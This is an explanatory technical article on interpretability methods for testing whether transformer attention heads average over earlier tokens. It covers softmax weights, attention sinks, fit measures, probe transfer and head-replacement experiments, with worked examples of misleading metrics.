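# Testing whether attention heads compute averages over past tokens

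## What an attention head computes, and when "it averages" is a real claim

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have described some heads as averaging over the tokens so far.

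Such an average can be useful to a model. Later layers can use the right one to recover what share of a text consists of equal signs, or how far a walker on a grid is from its starting point. An average is also convenient for researchers because its formula is short. They can compute it separately, compare it with the head's real output, and even substitute it for that output while the model runs. But they first have to state exactly what they are claiming, which is hard because the arithmetic of attention produces an average whatever the head is doing.

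### From tokens to a head's output

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately.

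Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value vector $W_V x_i$. Queries and keys determine how much each position counts. Value vectors are the material that the head carries over. A fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. At position $n$ the head adds

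$$o_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{n,i}\, W_O W_V x_i$$

where the attention weights $a_{n,i}$ come from a softmax:

$$a_{n,i} = \frac{e^{s_{n,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{n,j}}}, \qquad s_{n,i} = \frac{(W_Q x_n)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the same definition apart from the output matrix. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a step in which most models rescale $x_i$ before the head uses it.

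For example, if three positions have scores of 0, 0 and ln 2, the softmax exponentiates them to get 1, 1 and 2, then divides each by their sum, 4, to give weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half. The sums stop at $n$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The mask leaves the current position in, so "the tokens so far" normally includes the token at $n$.

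The output matrix $W_O$ is linear, so averaging the value vectors and then applying $W_O$ gives the same result as applying $W_O$ to each and then averaging. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it reads. An averaging claim concerns the weights $a_{n,i}$, while the content being averaged depends on the layer. In the first layer, $x_i$ reflects only the token at position $i$ and perhaps the position itself. Twenty layers later, earlier heads have mixed other tokens into $x_i$, so an even average over positions is no longer an even average over tokens.

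### Five claims about the weights

Softmax weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, or a convex combination, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) puts it. This is true of every softmax head, even one that copies a single name from ten lines up by putting a weight close to one on the name and close to zero elsewhere. Saying that a head "computes a weighted average" therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other softmax head. The claim is informative only if it restricts the weights, and versions of it range from severe restrictions to none.

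| Claim | Weights at position $n$ | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all positions so far | $1/n$ each | Some positions reliably get more weight than others |
| Equal weight on a subset | $1/m$ on each of the $m$ members, zero elsewhere | Appreciable weight outside the subset, or uneven weight inside it |
| Weights fixed by position | One list of numbers for each $n$, the same for every text | Different words in the same positions change the weights |
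| Weights that also depend on each token, with a near-constant softmax denominator | A number for each token and position, divided by a constant | Changing one token noticeably changes the weights of the others |
| Unrestricted weights | Any non-negative numbers that sum to one | Nothing |

A uniform average gives every position equal weight, which leaves nothing to adjust. Swapping the value vectors at positions 3 and 9, for example, would not change the output. Trained heads can come close to this. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained very small transformers on random walks, each a sequence of left, right, up and down moves that had to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The models saw up to eight moves at a time. In the first layer, attention spread almost evenly over all the moves so far. The value vectors for opposite moves lay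 opposite each other in a plane, so left cancelled right in the average and up cancelled down. This left the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps, plus a term that depended only on the step count. The pattern appeared in every variant of the task and across the architectures tested, though eight tokens from a vocabulary of four are far simpler than English text.

A claim that a head averages over a subset of positions has to specify the subset before anyone looks at the weights. Otherwise, one could define the subset as whichever positions received weight, and the claim would fit any head. The subset may depend only on position, such as one player's moves in a board game with strictly alternating turns, or on the words, such as "all the nouns". If it depends on the words, the claim is slightly out of order in the table, because weights that track the nouns are not fixed by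 position.

If a head's weights depend only on position, it computes a fixed weighted average. For instance, recent tokens might count for more than distant ones, whatever the words are. But fixed weights need not be spread over many tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next. A perfect previous-token head puts weight one on position $n-1$ in every text, so its weights are fixed even though it reads only one token. Elhage and colleagues show that a head of this kind, which always attends at the same offset, supplies one term of a convolution, the sliding filter used in image processing. For "averages" to mean "summarises many tokens", the definition must also require the weights to be spread out.

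Replacing one token usually changes the softmax denominator proportionally less when there are many tokens. The three scores from before have exponentials of 1, 1 and 2. If we replace the second token with one whose exponential is 5, the denominator rises from 4 to 8, and the weights of the first and third tokens halve although their scores haven't changed. With so few tokens, each one's contribution depends on the other tokens. If we make the same replacement among fifty tokens with exponentials of about 1, the denominator rises from 50 to 54, and the other weights fall by only about 7%. If the denominator stays that steady from text to text, we can treat it as a constant, and the head's output becomes a sum of separate contributions, one per token. This may describe some first-layer heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small.

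The heads at the bottom of the table have weights that depend on comparisons between tokens. An induction head, as Olsson and colleagues describe it, searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Although the formula makes its output a weighted average, in practice the head copies the token it attends to.

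No trained head will satisfy any of the restricted claims exactly, so each is really a claim about approximation. The size of the resulting error has a simple bound. Write $w_{n,i}$ for the weights that the claim predicts and $u_i$ for the value vector after the output matrix. Then

$$\Big\| \sum_i a_{n,i} u_i - \sum_i w_{n,i} u_i \Big\| \;\le\; \max_i \|u_i\| \cdot \sum_i |a_{n,i} - w_{n,i}|$$

If the weights are nearly right, the output is too, but the output can also be nearly right when the weights are not. Weights can be badly wrong at positions whose value vectors are tiny, or can shift between positions whose value vectors are almost the same, and the output will hardly change. Looking at the weights alone is therefore not enough to reject an averaging claim about the output.

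### A proof that one head can take a mean

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a single head can come arbitrarily close to putting equal weight on a subset of positions and none on the rest. Softmax can only approximate this because it gives some weight to every position with a finite score. Taking a mean over selected positions was one of the operations they needed to show that a transformer of fixed size can do arithmetic if it writes out its intermediate steps.

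Their lemma starts from a gap in the scores. For a given current position, some positions match a condition and others do not. Matching positions have a query-key product within $\rho$ of zero, and the rest have a product of $-\delta$ or lower. Let $M$ bound the size of the entries in the vectors and $n$ be the length of the sequence. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to $M$, provided that

$$\rho \le \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{16M\ln(4Mn/\varepsilon)},$$

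one causal head outputs the mean of the value vectors over the matching positions, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate.

The proof multiplies all the queries by $\lambda = \ln(4Mn/\varepsilon)/\delta$, which widens the gap between matching and non-matching scores. The exponential for a non-matching position is now at most $\varepsilon/(4Mn)$, so all such positions together hold less than $\varepsilon/(3M)$ of the weight. The matching scores are still within $\varepsilon/(16M)$ of zero, so their exponentials are nearly equal and the weights within the subset differ from an even split by at most $2\varepsilon/(3M)$ in total. The bound above multiplies the sum of these two amounts by $M$, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so long texts do not need enormous parameters.

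Feng and colleagues use the operation in two ways. In the first layer of their construction, they set the query and key matrices to zero, so every score is zero, every position matches, and the head takes a uniform average. The value is 1 for an equal sign and 0 for anything else, so the output is the fraction of tokens so far that are equal signs. An MLP multiplies this fraction by the position number to get the count. In the fourth layer, a head averages only over positions with the same count of equal signs as the current one, which are the positions since the latest equal sign.

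The parameters of these heads were chosen by hand, so the lemma shows that the architecture permits averaging, but not whether training ever finds such a head. The team also trained transformers that learned to solve the same arithmetic tasks correctly, step by step, but correct answers are no evidence that the heads follow the construction. To find out, one would have to measure whether a trained head's scores have the gap.

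### Averaging over positions and averaging over texts

The word "average" has a second use in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) defines both. The first is the head's contribution at one position of one text, which the head computes as the weighted sum over positions given earlier. The second is the corpus mean field, which a researcher computes by averaging that contribution over every place in a large body of text where the current token is, say, "October".

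A head's attention can look smooth when averaged over many texts even if the head doesn't average over tokens within any one text. For example, a head that always copied from the most recent verb would put nearly all its weight on a single position in each text. But the verb would be one token back in some texts and nine in others, so the head's mean attention over thousands of texts would slope gently over recent positions, much like that of a head that does blend them. Testing for averaging therefore requires the weights from individual texts.

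A head can also average over positions and still give different outputs for different texts. The head trained on grid walks takes an almost even average over positions, and its output differs from walk to walk because the displacement does. For walks that start and end at the same point, symmetry makes the mean displacement over all walks zero at every step, so averaging the head's output over those walks would erase the displacement it computes.

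Adler and colleagues measure how much a head depends on the particular context by the gap between its actual contribution and its mean field. Heads that rank high include positional ones, which makes sense because the corpus average is indexed by pairs of token types and does not record the tokens' positions. A head whose weights are fixed entirely by position can therefore differ greatly from its own average over texts.

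### Attention sinks

The most common obstacle to a uniform average in real language models is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models give a lot of attention weight to the opening tokens of a text even when these carry no relevant meaning, and named such tokens attention sinks. When they let Llama-2-13B keep only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position evidently mattered far more than the words.

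Their explanation is that the weights have to sum to one. A head with no useful output at some position must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is visible from every later position. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a theorem and an experiment on a task where the head should stay inactive except at a trigger token. At all other tokens, softmax models that solved the task put nearly all their weight on the first position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solved the task about as well and formed no sink.

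Attention weight on a sink adds little to a head's output because the sink's value vector is small. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first position received more than 0.3 of the weight on average over texts of 64 tokens. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B had a sink.

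For an averaging claim the effect is large. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the smallest GPT-2 model on texts of 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 0.563 of their weight on average. Even weighting would give it between 0.025 and 0.05. Taken as a claim about weights, the uniform average is plainly false for a typical head in those layers. (They left out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker.) The output is another matter. Suppose a head divides whatever the first position does not take equally among the rest:

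$$o_n = a_{n,1}\,u_1 + (1 - a_{n,1}) \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i$$

If $u_1$ is close to zero, the output points in the same direction as the plain average over positions 2 to $n$, but has only 44% of its length when $a_{n,1}$ is 0.56. A measure of fit that ignores length won't detect this difference. If $u_1$ is small but not negligible, the sink also adds roughly the same vector to every output, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) likens to a fixed bias term. So anyone proposing an average has to state whether it includes the first position, and with what weight.

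Some recent models relax the rule that the weights sum to one. GPT-OSS, a family of models from OpenAI, gives each head a learned number that is included in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra position. The model then discards that position's weight and, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, does not rescale the rest, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding a position whose value vector is zero. The first token may still act as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learned sink of this type but left it out of the final design, and the first token still drew substantial weight in several heads during the trial. In a model that does use a learned sink, the uniform average needs a scale factor that can change from one position to the next.

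## How the test is run: build the average, compare it, transfer a probe, replace the head

A claim that specifies the weights of the average predicts a vector at every position of every text. Researchers test the claim by computing that vector and checking how well it approximates the head's real output. They can measure the distance between the two, train a classifier on one and apply it to the other, or run the model with the approximation in place of the head's output. Most studies use only some of these tests.

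The practical tool is a hook, a function that reads or overwrites a model's internal vectors while it runs. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* documents hooks for one widely used open-source library. In outline, the test of a uniform average for a single head looks like this:

```
for each text:
    run the model and cache, for this head:
        v[i]      value vector at position i, before the output matrix
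        a[n,i]    attention weight from position n to position i
        z[n]      the head's own weighted sum
    check that z[n] = sum_i a[n,i] * v[i]

    w[n,i]  = 1/n if i <= n, else 0       # the claim
    zhat[n] = sum_i w[n,i] * v[i]         # what the claim predicts
    o[n], ohat[n] = W_O z[n], W_O zhat[n]
    at each n: compare ohat[n] with o[n], and w[n,:] with a[n,:]

fit a probe on o from training texts;     test it on o and ohat from new texts
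fit a probe on ohat from training texts;  test it on ohat and o from new texts

run the model on the new texts again, writing zhat[n] over z[n]
compare its predictions with those of the untouched model
```

The check in the first block catches indexing mistakes, which are easy to make here. For a fixed weighted average, `w` would hold weights estimated from the training texts.

The comparison has to go position by position because the uniform average matches the real output too easily at early positions. At position 1 there is only one token to attend to, so its weight is one and the two are exactly equal for every softmax head. A score pooled over many short texts includes a lot of these guaranteed matches, which inflate it.

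### Choices that change the answer

The biggest choice is how to treat the first token, because sinks take so much weight. TransformerLens adds a special start token to every text by default because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, so "all positions so far" may include a token that isn't in the text. The average can leave out the first position, include it with weight $1/n$, or give it the head's actual weight and split the rest evenly. When the first token's value vector is close to zero, the three approximations differ mainly in length. Using the head's actual sink weight will usually fit the length best. But this takes one number from the head at every position, so it can support only the weaker claim that the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over the other tokens.

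Whether the average includes the current token matters most near the start of a text. With even weighting, that token holds half of the weight at position 2 but only 2% at position 50. The choice also matters for heads that attend mainly to the current position. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern diagonal attention and finds that it is common in trained transformers. An average that includes the current token will partly match such a head, but only because of that token.

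The result can also depend on whether the vectors are compared before or after the output matrix. Only the product $W_O W_V$ affects what a head writes, and as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains, there are many ways to split that product into two matrices. If the head's weighted sum before the output matrix is (1, 1) and the approximation is (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 in $W_V$ and multiplying it by 10 in $W_O$ changes the vectors to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but doesn't change what the head writes. A cosine taken before the output matrix therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the product. Comparing after the output matrix avoids this problem. The library can also rewrite the two matrices so that $W_O$ acts as a rotation, in which case both comparisons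 give the same result.

Many models, including GPT-2, add a constant bias to every value vector. Because the weights sum to one, the bias passes through any average unchanged and ends up in both the real output and the approximation, which raises the cosine between them. By default, TransformerLens moves these biases out of the individual heads and into a single bias for the whole layer, so the same head can have different cosines depending on the settings used to load the model.

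Layer normalisation affects the test in two places. Because it is applied before the head, the approximation must average the value vectors that the head actually used. Averaging the raw residual-stream vectors and normalising afterwards gives a different result, because the longest vectors dominate the raw average. After the head, the next layer normalises the whole running sum, so the effect of an error in one head's output depends on the length of the rest of the sum. *further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, advises that one can mostly treat this later rescaling as a constant, unless the part of the model under study accounts for a good fraction of the residual stream's length.

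### Measures of fit

Let $o_n$ be the head output at position $n$, $\hat o_n$ its approximation, and $e_n = o_n - \hat o_n$ the error. A bar means an average over all the positions and texts scored.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{o_n \cdot \hat o_n}{\lVert o_n\rVert\,\lVert\hat o_n\rVert}$ | The lengths of both vectors |
| Relative error | $\dfrac{\lVert o_n - \hat o_n\rVert}{\lVert o_n\rVert}$ | Whether direction or length is at fault |
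| Centred variance explained | $1 - \dfrac{\sum_n \lVert e_n - \bar e\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert o_n - \bar o\rVert^2}$ | Any error that is the same everywhere |
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert a_{n,i} - w_{n,i}\rvert$ | What the positions contain |

Cosine similarity is the most popular of these measures, and it makes the approximation look best. If the cosine is $c$, the relative error is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ even after the best rescaling of the approximation. A cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of 44% of the output's length, and 0.99 leaves 14%. Without rescaling, the error can be much larger. In the sink example from GPT-2, the output had 44% of the length of the plain average and pointed the same way, so the cosine is 1, but the relative error is 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, which is worse than the error of 1 from approximating the output with a vector of zeros.

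It therefore makes sense to report the two together, as *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* (2026) does for vectors from audio models. That study pools its relative error, dividing the size of all the errors taken together by the size of all the real vectors taken together. Pooling lets the longest vectors dominate. In a head with a sink, those tend to come from positions where the head is active. That may be desirable, but the per-position error measures something different.

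Centred variance explained measures how well the approximation follows the head's output as it changes from position to position. The version in the table is the one that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses to score reconstructions of a model's internal vectors. A constant prediction scores 0, even if its cosine similarity to the output is high. An approximation that differs from the output by the same large vector everywhere scores 1, which is reasonable if the missing part is only a bias. The score also depends on length, so an approximation that is exactly twice the real output scores 0.

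Total variation distance is the share of weight that one would have to move to turn the head's weights into the claimed ones. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a head that copies one position out of ten, compared with even weights, it is 0.9. It also gives a tighter version of the earlier bound on the output error:

$$\lVert o_n - \hat o_n\rVert \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert a_{n,i} - w_{n,i}\rvert \cdot \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert$$

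where $u_i$ is again the value vector after the output matrix. The weight that both patterns share cancels, and what remains is a difference between two averages of the same vectors, which cannot lie further apart than the two most distant vectors do. When all the value vectors in a text are similar, the bound is small for any weights, so a good fit says little about them.

### Rivals that the average has to beat

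None of these numbers means much until one knows what a wrong hypothesis would score, and in real models wrong hypotheses can reach a high cosine. Any proposed average should face at least these competitors:

- **The current token alone**, $\hat o_n = u_n$, which is the right answer for a diagonal head.
- **Random weights**, non-negative and summing to one.
- **Shuffled positions**, where the head's real weights stay as they are but land on the wrong tokens of the same text.
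- **The head's mean output over other texts**, ideally computed separately for each position. It contains no information about the text in front of the model.

A uniform average will beat random weights and shuffled positions almost for free. If the random weights favour no position over another, they average out to $1/n$ each over many draws, and so do shuffled ones. Call the resulting vector $s$, and let $\hat o$ be the uniform average. Averaging over the draws gives

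$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o - s\rVert^2 = \lVert o - \hat o\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - \hat o\rVert^2$$

so the uniform average has the smaller expected squared error whatever the head does, even if it copies a single token. The margin doesn't help either, since it depends only on how much the random averages scatter. These two rivals are a fair test of a fixed weighted average, where the question is whether these particular weights on these particular positions do better than others. For a uniform claim, the harder competitors are the mean output and more specific averages, such as one over the last five tokens. In the first layer there is also a direct check. One can reorder the earlier tokens, run the model again, and see whether the head's output stays put, as a uniform average predicts it will.

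### Transferring a probe

A linear probe multiplies a vector $x$ by a learned direction $p$ and classifies $x$ as positive when $p \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold. Probe transfer means training a probe on real head outputs, say to detect whether a text is in Spanish, and then applying it unchanged to the approximations for texts not used in training. The reverse test means training a probe on approximations and testing it on real outputs.

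Each result needs to be compared with a ceiling, the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of vector. Suppose a probe trained on head outputs gets 95% on new head outputs but only 60% on approximations. If a probe trained on approximations gets 94% on new approximations, the approximations contain the information, but along a different direction or at a different scale. If that probe also gets about 60%, the average has lost the information.

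It is also sensible to run two kinds of probe, a trained classifier and a difference-of-means probe, which uses the direction from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. A trained classifier may put weight on a dimension only to cancel noise in another, and an average over many tokens won't have the same noise as the head's output. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes on two language models, five times each on different subsets of the data. The median cosine between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for difference-of-means directions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that a difference-of-means probe transfers between two sets of vectors to the extent that their class-difference directions align.

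It is tempting to skip the transfer and compare the two trained probes' directions by cosine instead, but this works badly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in several domains and tested each in the others. The plain cosine between two probes' directions $p$ and $q$ accounted for 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A version that uses the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test vectors accounted for 98%:

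$$\cos_\Sigma(p, q) = \frac{p^\top \Sigma\, q}{\sqrt{p^\top \Sigma\, p}\,\sqrt{q^\top \Sigma\, q}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Plain cosine counts thousands of dimensions along which the data hardly vary. In an earlier case with a similar result, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, trained a probe to read the last digit of number tokens. Its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.71 with matching directions the team had found by another method, yet the probe correctly read 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as months and letters.

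### A copying head that passes the test

Probe transfer can succeed on a head that does no averaging. For example, at position 10, a head might put all its weight on position 1. If only one direction of the value vectors matters, with a value of 1 for token A and 0 for any other token, and half of the texts have A at position 1, a probe trained on the head's output puts its threshold at 0.5 and is always right.

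If A never occurs anywhere else, the uniform average is 0.1 when A is at position 1 and 0 when it isn't. Neither value exceeds 0.5, so the probe always outputs no and its accuracy falls to chance. But the average still ranks every yes case above every no case. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (also AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting half. The AUC here is 1, so a researcher who looked only at AUC would conclude that the average works, even though the head ignores nine out of ten tokens.

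Now let A also appear at each of the other nine positions with probability one half. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the number of A's at those nine positions in a yes text and a no text. The average reads $(1+B)/10$ in the yes text and $B'/10$ in the no text, and

$$\text{AUC} = P(B \ge B') + \tfrac12 P(B' = B + 1) \approx 0.593 + 0.083 \approx 0.68.$$

| | A never occurs elsewhere | A occurs elsewhere half the time |
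|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on head outputs, tested on averages: accuracy | 50% | 62% |
| The same probe: AUC | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained and tested on averages: accuracy | 100% | 62% |
| Probe trained on averages, tested on head outputs: accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rose even though the ranking got much worse, because the extra A's happen to lift the readings close to the old threshold. The last row is more worrying because a probe trained on averages reads the copying head perfectly in both cases. It can do this because the head's output is an exaggerated, cleaner version of what the probe learned to detect.

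Comparing each transfer with its ceiling doesn't catch the problem when A is common. Probes trained on head outputs and probes trained on averages both get 62% on averages, so the transfer looks complete. The difference between the two ceilings, 100% for head outputs and 62% for averages, reveals the problem. The results should therefore include both same-source accuracies, along with accuracy and AUC for transfer in both directions. The property should also be one that other tokens in the text can interfere with.

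Real probes also lose their threshold and keep their ranking. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a probe on a video-language model to detect whether the footage so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question. They then applied it unchanged to a different benchmark, which changed the data but not the way of combining tokens. The transferred probe's AUC was 0.748, against 0.832 for a probe trained on the new benchmark. But the transferred probe called 99.3% of the cases ready when only 13% were, and its accuracy was 13.8%. A new threshold raised its accuracy to 86.8%, but always answering "not ready" would have scored 86.9%, so accuracy can't show what the probe has kept when one answer is much more common than the other.

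### Properties of the whole text

Some properties will transfer under almost any weights. Suppose that every value vector in a text carries the same signal, for instance a direction $d$ that is present if the text is in Spanish ($y = 1$) and absent if it isn't ($y = 0$), plus noise that differs from token to token. Then for any weights that sum to one,

$$\sum_i w_i (y\,d + \epsilon_i) = y\,d + \sum_i w_i \epsilon_i.$$

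A signal shared by all the tokens, such as the language of the text, is equally strong in the output whether the head copies one token, averages them all or weights them at random. Only the amount of noise differs. If the noise is independent across tokens with variance $\sigma^2$, its variance in the output is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$. This equals $\sigma^2$ for a head that copies and $\sigma^2/n$ for an even average over $n$ tokens. A language probe that transfers well therefore shows that the texts differ in language, but provides almost no information about how the head weights tokens.

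In the first layer, where each vector still reflects a single token, the signal is uneven but widespread. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* argues that at this depth, language, sentiment and writing style can show up only as different mixtures of tokens. Any weighting that covers enough of the text will pick up such a mixture, so it is better to test a property that changes within a text or depends on the positions of particular tokens.

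An experiment by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives an idea of how much information a plain mean retains. It compared three probes that classify a whole text from the hidden states of two small language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers each. One probe used the mean of all the token vectors, another used only the last token's vector, and an attention probe learned its own weights over positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the multi-head attention probe to Shabalin and Belrose in 2025. Each head has one learned query, which gives each token a single score, and a learned preference for earlier or later positions. The queries start at zero, so apart from that positional preference the probe begins as a plain mean and moves away from it during training only if doing so helps.

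The mean generally beat the last token on one group of datasets, which includes product reviews, news topics and attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, but generally did worse than the last token on another group, called Neurons-In-A-Haystack. On the first group, a probe with learned weights mostly outperformed the mean when it had eight heads, but had mixed results with one. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, even one head improved on the mean, though eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. For many whole-text labels, a plain mean of the hidden states is already a strong summary, so a probe will find the label in it whether or not any head in the model averages. These probes pooled residual-stream vectors, so their results are evidence about what a mean can hold, not about what any particular head computes.

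The mean probes also did better with the L-BFGS optimiser than with AdamW. Same-source accuracy is a ceiling only if the probe was trained as well as possible. Otherwise, a transferred probe can appear to match a ceiling that is too low.

EleutherAI also measured how widely the attention probes spread their weights, by dividing the entropy of the weights by the entropy of uniform weights over the same number of tokens. The same ratio can be used for a model's own heads. It is 1 for a head that computes a uniform average and 0 for a head that puts all its weight on one token. Unlike raw entropy, it doesn't rise just because the text is longer.

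### Replacing the head

Neither similarity nor probe transfer shows whether the model uses the part of the output that the average gets right. The replacement test checks this by running the model with the approximation in place. One way is to overwrite the attention weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) did this for groups of heads, setting every allowed weight to one over the number of positions so far and leaving the other heads unchanged. When the heads are in several layers, this has an advantage over inserting a cached average. Replacing an early head changes the value vectors of later ones, so an average cached from the original run would be out of date, while the new weights apply to the current value vectors.

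The alternative is to overwrite the head's weighted sum before the output matrix is applied. GPT-2 joins the sums from all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by this matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made its change after this step, where a head-sized slice contains contributions from every head. To measure the difference, Huang set each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small to zero in turn, once before the matrix and once after, and recorded the damage on a simple copying task. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

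Accuracy can miss the effect of replacing a head. GPT-2 Small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy there could not fall. It got 99.5% of the copying questions right, but the probability it gave the correct answer could fall a good deal without changing its answer. The log-probability of the correct answer changed in both cases. For an averaging claim, the natural choices are the loss on ordinary text and the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement. The KL divergence is stricter, since changes in predictions can cancel out in the average loss.

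A raw change in loss needs a scale. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a common one, here with $L$ for the loss:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement costs nothing, and 0 means that it is no better than removing the component. The catch is in what "removing" means. Setting a head's output to zero takes away both its average output and the variation around that average, while substituting its mean over many texts takes away only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) spells out. Scores on the two scales are not comparable, a point that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes about the same formula. Take a model with a loss of 3.00 that rises to 3.02 with the uniform average in place, 3.03 with the mean output and 3.10 with zeros. The average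 scores 0.80 against zeros but only 0.33 against the mean output. For an averaging claim the mean output is the better baseline, because the claim is about how the head responds to the text in front of it. (The term "mean ablation" needs care, since *Spontaneous Context Restoration* uses it for uniform attention weights.)

A small rise in loss may also just mean that the head hardly matters. Huang's five most important heads were chosen on half of the copying examples and tested one at a time on the other half. The average drop in log-probability was 0.41 nats per head, compared with 0.03 for five heads picked at random, so on a task like this almost any replacement would seem to work for most heads. A large rise may come from the length of the replacement vector rather than its content. In a head with a strong sink, the uniform average can be more than twice as long as the real output, and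 the model may react to the unfamiliar size. Rerunning the replacement with the approximation rescaled to the real output's length separates the effect of length from that of content.

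## How high a cosine can be when a head does not average

A head that copies a single token can have a cosine above 0.95 with the uniform average, as long as the value vectors it reads have enough in common. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions, and each value vector, after the output matrix, is the sum of two parts: a vector of length 3 that is the same at every position, and a vector of length 1 that belongs to that position alone. Suppose also that all these directions are at right angles to one another. With $c$ for the shared direction and $e_i$ for the individual ones, each of length 1,

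$$u_i = 3c + e_i.$$

The head puts all its weight on the first position, so its output is $o = 3c + e_1$, which has length $\sqrt{9 + 1} \approx 3.16$. The uniform average is $\hat o = 3c + \tfrac{1}{10}(e_1 + \dots + e_{10})$, which has length $\sqrt{9 + 10/100} \approx 3.02$. Their dot product is 9 from the shared part plus 1/10 from $e_1$, so

$$\cos(o, \hat o) = \frac{9.1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{9.1}} = \sqrt{0.91} \approx 0.954.$$

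If we subtract $3c$ from both vectors, the dot product is 1/10 and the lengths are 1 and $\sqrt{1/10}$, so the cosine is $0.1/0.316 \approx 0.316$.

To compute the centred variance, suppose the shared part is the same in every text and the individual parts vary around a mean of zero. The head's output then varies around $3c$ with a mean squared deviation of 1. The uniform average's error is $0.9e_1 - 0.1(e_2 + \dots + e_{10})$, which has squared length $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$, so the uniform average explains 10% of the variance. The head's mean output, $3c$, already has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.949$ with the real output.

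For any attention weights $a_i$, the same arithmetic gives a raw cosine of $\sqrt{9.1/(9 + \sum a_i^2)}$, where $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 for a head that copies and 1/10 for one that averages all ten tokens.

| What the head does | Raw cosine | Cosine without the shared part | Centred variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one token | 0.954 | 0.316 | 10% |
| Averages two tokens | 0.979 | 0.447 | 20% |
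| Averages five tokens | 0.995 | 0.707 | 50% |
| Averages all ten | 1 | 1 | 100% |

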